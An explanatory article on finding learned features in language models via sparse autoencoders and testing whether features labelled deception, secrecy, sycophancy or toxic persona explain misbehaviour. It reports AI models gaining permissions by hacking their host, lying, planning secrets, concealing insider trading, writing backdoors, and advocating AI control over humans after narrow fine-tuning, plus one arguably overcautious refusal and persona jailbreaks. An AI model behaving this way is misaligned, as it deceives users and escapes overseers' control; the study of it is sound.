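# Finding learned features linked to undesirable model behaviour, and what such features can and cannot explain

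## What a learned feature is and what a claim about one must show

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its predictions. Reading the weights directly explains almost nothing about why a model flatters a user or hides a mistake. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Since 2023, much of the field has worked with learned features, which are units that a second neural network extracts from the internal activity of the first. Many of these features become active on text about one recognisable subject, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or insincere praise. Some respond to subjects relevant to safety, such as deception and power-seeking, and researchers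 have used them to look for, monitor, change and explain unwanted behaviour in models.

How much such a feature can explain depends on how researchers obtained it and on which tests they have put it through.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, and each layer then updates the list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It often has several thousand entries, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

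Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the activation of each token separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out, both parts add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

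Here $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream activation after layer $\ell$, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. What an early layer adds to the stream stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so the stream is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

The neurons are in the MLP block. Each one takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is a reasonable first place to look for a single concept. There is no similar reason to look at single coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate them all, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and get a model that computes the same thing.

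But neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the small language model trained for the paper responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one has fired.

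Two hypotheses led researchers to look elsewhere. One is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An early hint came from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept, while the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues list several known representations that do not fit the strong version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

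According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could work. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore give a very large number of concepts their own directions, though an active concept would slightly change the readings along every direction that overlaps with its own. This interference stays low if the concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any moment.

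Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example. A single number can store two on-or-off concepts if the first adds 1 when present and the second subtracts 1. A positive number then signals the first concept and a negative number the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each concept appears independently in one text in a hundred, both appear together in one text in ten thousand.

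Elhage and colleagues found that networks learned similar schemes in training. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important concepts when all five were almost always present, but stored all five as a pentagon of overlapping directions when each was absent 90% of the time.

Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even in models they had trained in a way that excludes superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts are represented by perpendicular directions at an angle to the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap.

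### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold at least roughly, each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large, unknown collection. Recovering the collection is a problem that mathematicians call dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few features at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, use the following form. The encoder computes a strength for each feature:

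$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In these equations, $x$ is the activation, a vector of length $D$, and $F$ is the number of features, usually much larger than $D$. For feature $i$, $w_i$ is the vector of encoder weights, $b_i$ is a constant that shifts the threshold at which the feature switches on, $f_i(x)$ is the resulting strength, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The full set of features is called the dictionary. Some groups, including OpenAI, call a feature a latent.

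Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\,\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over a large sample of activations, and $\|\cdot\|$ for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x-\hat{x}$, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

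The sparsity penalty matters because a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that without the penalty, the encoder could simply memorise its input. Training by small adjustments needs a penalty that changes smoothly, so a direct count of active features, which changes in jumps, is unsuitable.

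For example, suppose a dictionary has three features of length 1, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features can together rebuild the activation exactly, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. The third can do so alone, at strength 2.0. The reconstruction error is zero both times, so the loss is $2.8\lambda$ with the first two features and $2.0\lambda$ with the third, and training favours the third. The encoder then has to give the other two a strength of 0 on this activation, which is why its weights need not match the feature directions. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75), for example, give the first feature a strength of 1 on the activation (1, 0) and 0 on (1.2, 1.6).

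The sparsity penalty also distorts the result a little. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the lowest loss for this activation comes at a strength of 1.9 instead of 2.0, because reducing the strength lowers the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The rebuilt activation is then (1.14, 1.52), with an error of (0.06, 0.08). Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and several newer designs avoid it. A top-k SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token. The basic design is still in use, though. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an encoder, a decoder and a loss with one term for reconstruction and one for sparsity.

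An SAE learns whichever directions reconstruct a particular sample of activations using few active features at a time. Its loss does not take into account concepts, human understanding or what the model does next, and a different dictionary may reconstruct the activations equally well. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the model's true features. Dictionary training can also go wrong in other ways, such as by producing features that never fire or that duplicate one another.

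### Labels

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, another language model usually does this last step. The result is the feature's label, a short description such as "sycophantic praise".

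A feature's label summarises its strongest activations. For each of four features with simple labels, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating passages fitted the label. The passages that activated a feature most strongly fitted its label well, and the fit weakened as activation fell. Their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. These weak activations could reflect a related meaning, interference between directions, or a label that is slightly wrong.

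### Steering and clamping

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while the model runs. Clamping is the form of steering that fixes a dictionary feature at a chosen strength. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They then set the chosen feature to strength $c$ in the reconstruction, put the error back unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. In symbols, the new activation is

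$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

and they apply the change at every token. In the two-dimensional example with shrinkage, clamping the feature (0.6, 0.8) from 1.9 to 5 turns the activation (1.2, 1.6) into (3.06, 4.08). Clamping it to 0 leaves (0.06, 0.08). That remainder is the untouched error, and it points along the very direction the clamp was supposed to remove, so switching off a feature may leave a trace of its concept behind.

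Researchers usually quote clamping strengths as multiples of the feature's highest activation observed on ordinary text. At 10 times that maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature led Claude 3 Sonnet to describe itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues typically needed values outside the observed range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features are normally active together and they changed only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the output usually degenerated into repetition.

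### Probes, contrast directions and transcoders

Researchers can also find directions without a dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on labelled activations, for example from honest and dishonest answers. Training produces a vector $w$ and a threshold, and the probe classifies the property as present when $w \cdot x$ exceeds the threshold. A contrast direction is simpler. It is the average activation on texts that have the property minus the average on texts that lack it.

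Both supervised methods start from a property that somebody has already chosen, whereas an SAE needs only unlabelled activations and may find a concept that nobody thought to look for. The supervised methods also depend on the example texts. Suppose the activations for texts with the property average (1.2, 1.6). If those for texts without it average (0, 0), the contrast direction is (1.2, 1.6), but if they average (1.2, 0), it is (0, 1.6), even though the concept is the same. In a model, any accidental difference between the two sets of texts, such as their length or tone, affects the direction in the same way.

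Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven features that had steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully. For each feature, they built a contrast direction from the few examples that had been enough to find it. Two of these directions steered about as well as the features, and the other five did not produce the expected change. The result is little evidence about contrast directions built from hundreds of examples, which they expect may match or beat features. Barez and colleagues likewise suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable when the concept is already known.

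A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict the output of a component, such as an MLP block, from that component's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation instead of a single activation.

### Four tests for a claim about a feature

Readers can draw several conclusions from a label like "deception", and each needs its own evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The lowest is that an activation carries some information about a concept. The highest is that an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts what the model will do under changes that weren't used to construct the explanation. Four more practical tests cover most of the claims between these two levels.

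Specificity is the degree to which a feature fires only when its concept is present, and sensitivity is the degree to which it fires whenever the concept is present. A feature can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 texts involve deception and that a feature fires on 20 texts, 18 of them deceptive. Its specificity in this sense, which statisticians would call precision, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its sensitivity is 18 out of 50, or 36%. Someone who checked only the texts on which the feature fired would think it excellent, even though a monitor that relied on it would miss 32 of the 50 deceptive texts.

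Labelling uses only texts on which a feature fires, so it cannot reveal this weakness. Templeton and colleagues tried to measure sensitivity and found it difficult, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept and partly because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided relying on the label. They had language models write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire, although human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Across seven types of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew larger, so a larger dictionary does not necessarily make detection more reliable.

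The third test is the effect on behaviour. A feature could respond perfectly to a concept but have no effect on the rest of the network, and only an intervention can rule that out. Barez and colleagues divide the test into three parts. Necessity measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the feature. If a model answers deceptively on 40 of 100 prompts, and on 10 after the removal, the feature's necessity score is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. Sufficiency measures whether activating the feature alone produces the behaviour. The third part, which they also call specificity, measures side effects on behaviours that should stay the same. Comparing the results with those of random interventions of the same size guards against mistaking general damage for a targeted effect.

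A feature that is active during an undesirable behaviour can reduce that behaviour. A 2026 guide to interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes took overly aggressive actions such as hacking the computer it ran on to gain more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code patterns were active during these episodes, but blocking them made the model more aggressive. The blog's explanation is that the features helped the model recognise an action as a risk to avoid. The labels accurately described the features' content, but anyone who inferred from them that the features drove the behaviour would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

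The fourth test is how much of the model's activity the features account for. A common measure is unexplained variance, the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A second measure, loss recovery, is how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions. It weights activity by its effect on the model's predictions rather than by its size.

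Researchers can also check whether a dictionary has features for particular concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had roughly 34 million features. A missing feature does not show that the model lacks the concept, because several features together may specify it. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Coverage matters most for claims that a model lacks some behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, describes the ambition of a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception, but a dictionary that lacks features for about 40%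 of London boroughs cannot support such a guarantee.

### Representing deception, being able to deceive, and deceiving

Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". Any model trained on novels, court reports and news will represent deception, because without doing so it could hardly predict the next word of a story about a con artist. High specificity and sensitivity on such texts show that the model represents deception and that a particular feature tracks that representation.

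Researchers can separately show that a model is able to lie by getting it to produce a competent lie, through a prompt or steering. Evidence from steering needs care, because clamping a feature far beyond its normal range may produce behaviour that the model would never otherwise show. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features for hatred, Claude 3 Sonnet produced hateful tirades, but they stress that this does not mean it would do so in normal operation.

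Evidence that a model is deceiving someone has to come from the conversation itself, without any clamping. The model's answer must have been false or misleading, and its activations should indicate that the correct information was available. If a feature is to explain the deception, it should be active at that moment, and removing it should change the answer. Activity alone is weak evidence, because a deception feature may also fire while a model explains a fraud to its likely victim or refuses to help commit one. Similarly, features for dangerous AI became active when users asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, but Templeton and colleagues point out that the model may simply have used them to explain that its training had made it harmless.

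## Claude 3 Sonnet: searching millions of features for ones tied to harm

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a search for safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model then in use by its customers. Eight months earlier, its researchers had extracted understandable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a full-sized model. The 2024 study, by Templeton and colleagues, showed that it did. Far more capable models have since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, but other researchers have copied the study's methods and tested its claims.

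### Three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The SAEs had different numbers of dead features, meaning features that never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features (approx.) |
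|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The number of live features limits how rare a concept a dictionary can cover. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text. A dictionary with *N* live features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in *N* tokens, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features for the same chance. A kind of misbehaviour that people seldom write about could therefore easily lack its own feature.

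### Finding candidates

Nobody could read through millions of features, so the researchers had to narrow the search. They mainly ran chosen prompts through the model and looked at which features fired, using automatically generated labels as a guide. The strongest features on a single prompt often concerned punctuation or particular words, so the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only features that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on similar prompts about something else. Claude models wrote some of these prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find a feature for unsafe code, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the feature strengths from a small set of secure and vulnerable programs.

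The researchers also looked for features with directions similar to that of a known feature. Such features tend to have related meanings, so one useful feature can lead to others. For example, they found features for trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt near a feature for inner conflict.

Another method, attribution, estimates how much each active feature contributes to a particular output. Suppose the model is choosing between two next tokens, A and B, and gives them the scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

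$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x(\ell_A - \ell_B)$ describes how A's lead over B changes when the activation changes slightly. Its product with $d_i$ gives the change per unit of the feature. If a feature has strength 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to A's lead, its attribution is 1.5, so switching it off should cut the lead by about 1.5. This is an estimate, because the later layers don't respond in exact proportion to the change. An exact answer requires setting the feature to zero and running the model again, which is called ablation.

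On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that a feature's attribution correlated at about 0.8 with the effect of ablating it, while its activation strength correlated at only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, mattered a great deal to the answer but was only the 70th most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it suggests that a list of the most active features can be a poor guide to why a model gave an answer.

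When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, Sonnet began its refusal with "I cannot". Attribution also showed that the feature contributing most to "cannot" fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. In a list of active features, its label could easily be misread as a sign of harmful behaviour, but here the feature supported the refusal.

### What clamping the features did

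The unsafe-code feature fires on security vulnerabilities in programs, on discussions of them, and even on images of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE's training data contained no images. In a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory, Sonnet normally reserved the 14 bytes needed, 13 for the characters and one to mark the end, and released the memory afterwards. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet reserved only 13 bytes and never released them. The copy then runs past the end of the reserved memory, a common security hole called a buffer overflow.

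A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system. The backdoor feature fires on discussions of backdoors and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Clamping it caused Sonnet to write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. The code included helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`. Someone trying to plant a backdoor unnoticed would be unlikely to choose that name, so the feature may have introduced the topic of backdoors without any tendency to conceal one.

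The researchers tested the sycophantic praise feature with a prompt in which a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Sonnet normally replied that the saying was old and well known. When the researchers set the feature to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius.

The scam-email result is weaker than it first appears. The prompt requested an email asking someone to send the user money, and Sonnet refused, saying this could be fraud. With the feature set to 10 times its maximum, Sonnet wrote an urgent request for $1,000,000. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), describes this as overcoming the model's harmlessness training. But the prompt did not mention fraud, so the normal refusal was arguably overcautious, and the email was a generic plea with no invented identity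 or story. Anthropic also suggests that the feature ordinarily helps Claude recognise scams and warn users about them.

The secrecy feature produced the behaviour closest to what safety researchers fear. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, Sonnet planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad, a space it had been given for reasoning before answering.

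There was also a feature for treacherous turns. In AI safety, a treacherous turn happens when a system that behaved well while weak turns against its overseers. The feature fires most strongly on more ordinary examples, including a buyer that changes its conduct after completing a takeover, websites that introduce advertising once they dominate a market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. In their appendix, Templeton and colleagues also label the feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". They describe no clamping experiment with it, so the only evidence about the feature comes from the texts that activate it.

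All of these results are individual demonstrations that the researchers selected. The researchers did not measure how often clamping produced the behaviour across many prompts, or what else it changed. Under Barez and colleagues' three-part test, the demonstrations are evidence that the features are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that they are necessary, because nobody checked whether removing a feature stopped Sonnet from flattering or deceiving a user in a case where it had done so unprompted.

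### The word that Sonnet claimed to forget

One experiment started from an untruth that Sonnet produced without any steering. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a word and asked it to forget it. A transformer cannot do this, because the word remains in the text it uses to predict every later token. Sonnet reliably claimed to have forgotten the word anyway.

Among the features active immediately before this reply, the researchers found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. The ordinary text that activates it most strongly includes a character in "a terrible quandary" and someone torn over an arbitration clause. When they clamped the feature to twice its maximum activation just before the reply, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not actually forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also led to an accurate answer.

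This example shows an advantage of unsupervised methods. Someone building a probe to catch this untruth would probably have collected examples of lying and not thought of internal conflict. The accurate explanation also suggests that the model had the necessary information available when it gave the false reply.

It is less clear that the false reply was deception. People say "consider it forgotten" without meaning it literally, and Sonnet may have been imitating that convention. The conflict feature was already active when Sonnet gave the false reply, so its ordinary activity was not enough to produce a truthful one. Templeton and colleagues did not test what happened without the feature, or whether it stayed inactive when Sonnet complied with requests honestly. A monitor built on this feature might miss most lies and raise an alarm whenever a user asked for advice about a difficult choice.

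### Features and contrast directions

Contrast directions take much less compute to find than a dictionary of millions of features, but they steered the model as well as features did in only two of the seven cases described above. Those two cases involved a feature for awareness of gender bias in professions and one for agreement. In the other five, which concerned secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and methamphetamine, only the features steered the model usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that most strongly activated the contrast directions, but could not work out what any of the directions represented.

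The test favoured features in two ways. Templeton and colleagues included only cases in which steering with features had already worked, so they could not have found a case where only the contrast direction worked. They also built each contrast direction from just one or two examples with the property and one or two without it. However, they tuned the strength of each direction by hand, so a badly chosen strength is less likely to explain the result. Other groups later compared steering methods and probes more systematically.

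Whether a dictionary takes less effort than probes depends on how many concepts someone wants to study. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once, and finding a feature afterwards usually takes only a few prompts. A probe needs little compute, but someone has to collect labelled examples for every new concept.

### The authors' own caveats

Templeton and colleagues state that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They claim only that many seem plausibly useful. They were not surprised to find such features in a model trained on so much human writing.

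The researchers considered it more important to find out when the features fire. Their open questions included which features are active during jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and whether features could reveal that further training had made a model more likely to misbehave. They also named two ways their results could mislead, though they had seen no evidence of either. A dictionary might divide a concept such as dishonesty into features arbitrarily, so that a different dictionary would lead to different conclusions. A feature's effects might also not match the texts on which it fires.

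The paper also lists more basic limitations. There is no correct answer to check a dictionary against. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations between a user and an assistant, which are what Sonnet was built for. A concept may also be spread over several layers, and a dictionary at the middle layer would then miss whatever the later layers add. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, and that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computation than training the model. Even a complete set would not explain how the features work together to produce an answer.

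"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports some grounds for optimism. Features learned from text also responded to images, and they often responded both to general discussion of a problem and to specific instances of it. If this is true of deception, a dictionary trained on writing about lies might also detect a model's own lies.

### Do features labelled "deception" fire when a model lies?

Outside researchers could not examine Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so they tested the approach on models with public weights. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the basic experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using published dictionaries of about 32,000 features per layer. A feature for coffee fired on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it worked as expected. But another feature, labelled "references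 to coffee", also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on a camera's exposure setting. These few examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that an automatic label can describe a fragment of a word as a concept.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested labels for deception directly in *The Secret Agenda*, a small study by independent researchers. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. The model received a prewritten transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. It was the hidden leader of the Fascists and would win if the others elected it president. Two players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced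 them. The model then had to give its speech, in which claiming to be a Liberal would be a lie.

All 38 models tested lied at least once. The lying rates are less informative, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The prompt began with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so the experiment cannot show that models lie spontaneously. It did provide clear, deliberate falsehoods on which to test features.

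DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the first test with about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation" and checked whether the matching features fired when the model lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The pattern was the same in transcripts from an earlier experiment in which an AI stock trader concealed insider trading from its managers.

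In the second test, DeLeeuw and colleagues tried steering Llama 3.3 70B, using a feature dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire. This version of the game had snails and slugs in place of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 features one at a time, including features for lying, scheming and "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Even with a deception feature at its minimum, the model, playing the leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering tool itself was working.

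An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but made the output badly incoherent. Maximising a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

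The last exception helps to reconcile these results with Anthropic's. Templeton and colleagues turned a secrecy feature up and got a plan to lie, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly turned deception features down and failed to stop a lie. Both results can hold because a feature may be able to start a behaviour that the model can also produce without it. A concept may also be divided among many features. One San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became eleven narrower ones in its largest. If deception is divided similarly, suppressing one feature at a time would leave the rest in place. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the features involved in lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that removing them destroys both abilities.

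The features that stayed inactive could track the topic of deception accurately and still miss the act of lying. The texts behind a "deception" label are mostly about deception, and Anthropic's list includes "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". A lie usually doesn't mention deceit. A player who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" uses the same words as an honest player.

*The Secret Agenda* shows that a feature with a convincing label may not respond to a model's own lies. It does not show that Anthropic's features would have failed the same test, because it used different models, far smaller dictionaries and labels from other sources. DeLeeuw and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend beyond the dictionaries they examined. Templeton and colleagues never measured whether their deception features respond to the model's own lies, so their hope that features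 for general discussions of a behaviour would also detect specific instances of it remains untested for lying by the model, the case that matters most.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared average feature strengths between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The two groups separated clearly. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may only distinguish trading from not trading, and so be of little use for detecting dishonesty about a trade.

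Features can also be chosen by their effect rather than their labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model holds a secret key and an answer counts as deceptive if it does not reveal the key. The researchers raised or lowered a feature by five times its original strength, and kept it if the answer flipped from deceptive to non-deceptive or the reverse. This produced 112 features over many prompts. Each had at least changed the behaviour, which none of the silent "deception" features in Gemma had been shown to do. But a large enough change to a feature can also flip an answer by disrupting the model generally, so the researchers compared the ten features that occurred most often with 100 random groups of ten. The definition of deception is also loose, because it includes openly refusing to reveal the key, which does not deceive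 anyone.

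## GPT-4o: features behind misalignment that spreads from narrow training

When an unwanted behaviour appears after a known round of training, researchers can look for the features whose activity changed during that training, rather than searching for features by label. OpenAI did this in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

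Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original discovery in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

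Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for vulnerabilities for a purpose such as teaching. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the examples imply.

### How OpenAI searched for the features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer, in any of the areas, made it broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested a bank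 robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The researchers measured misalignment with 44 open-ended prompts. A grading model assessed the answers, and the misalignment score was the percentage that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A separate incoherence score measured how often a model's answers were garbled.

They then used model diffing, which compares a model's features before and after further training. Their SAE had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, because they expected the relevant concepts to have formed by then. For each feature $i$, they computed the change in average strength on the 44 prompts:

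$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

Ranking features by $\Delta_i$, averaged over nine misaligned models, gave each one a number, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase. (Researchers can rank individual neurons in the same way.)

Wang and colleagues then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, adding each one at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, so that a feature could not get a high score by making the model incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects, and only then read the texts that activated them most.

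### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10 had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as German airmen in the Second World War laughing about the buildings they had shelled. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Its peak strength distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a type of character rather than a single trait, and they call features of this kind "persona features". Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

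Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature produced misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain. When a prompt offered one wish, the steered model's answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the misaligned models away from the feature made them less misaligned. Both results stayed within the 10% limit on incoherence. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that steering away from the feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also describes steering as a "blunt instrument", since steered answers sometimes broke off or stopped making sense.

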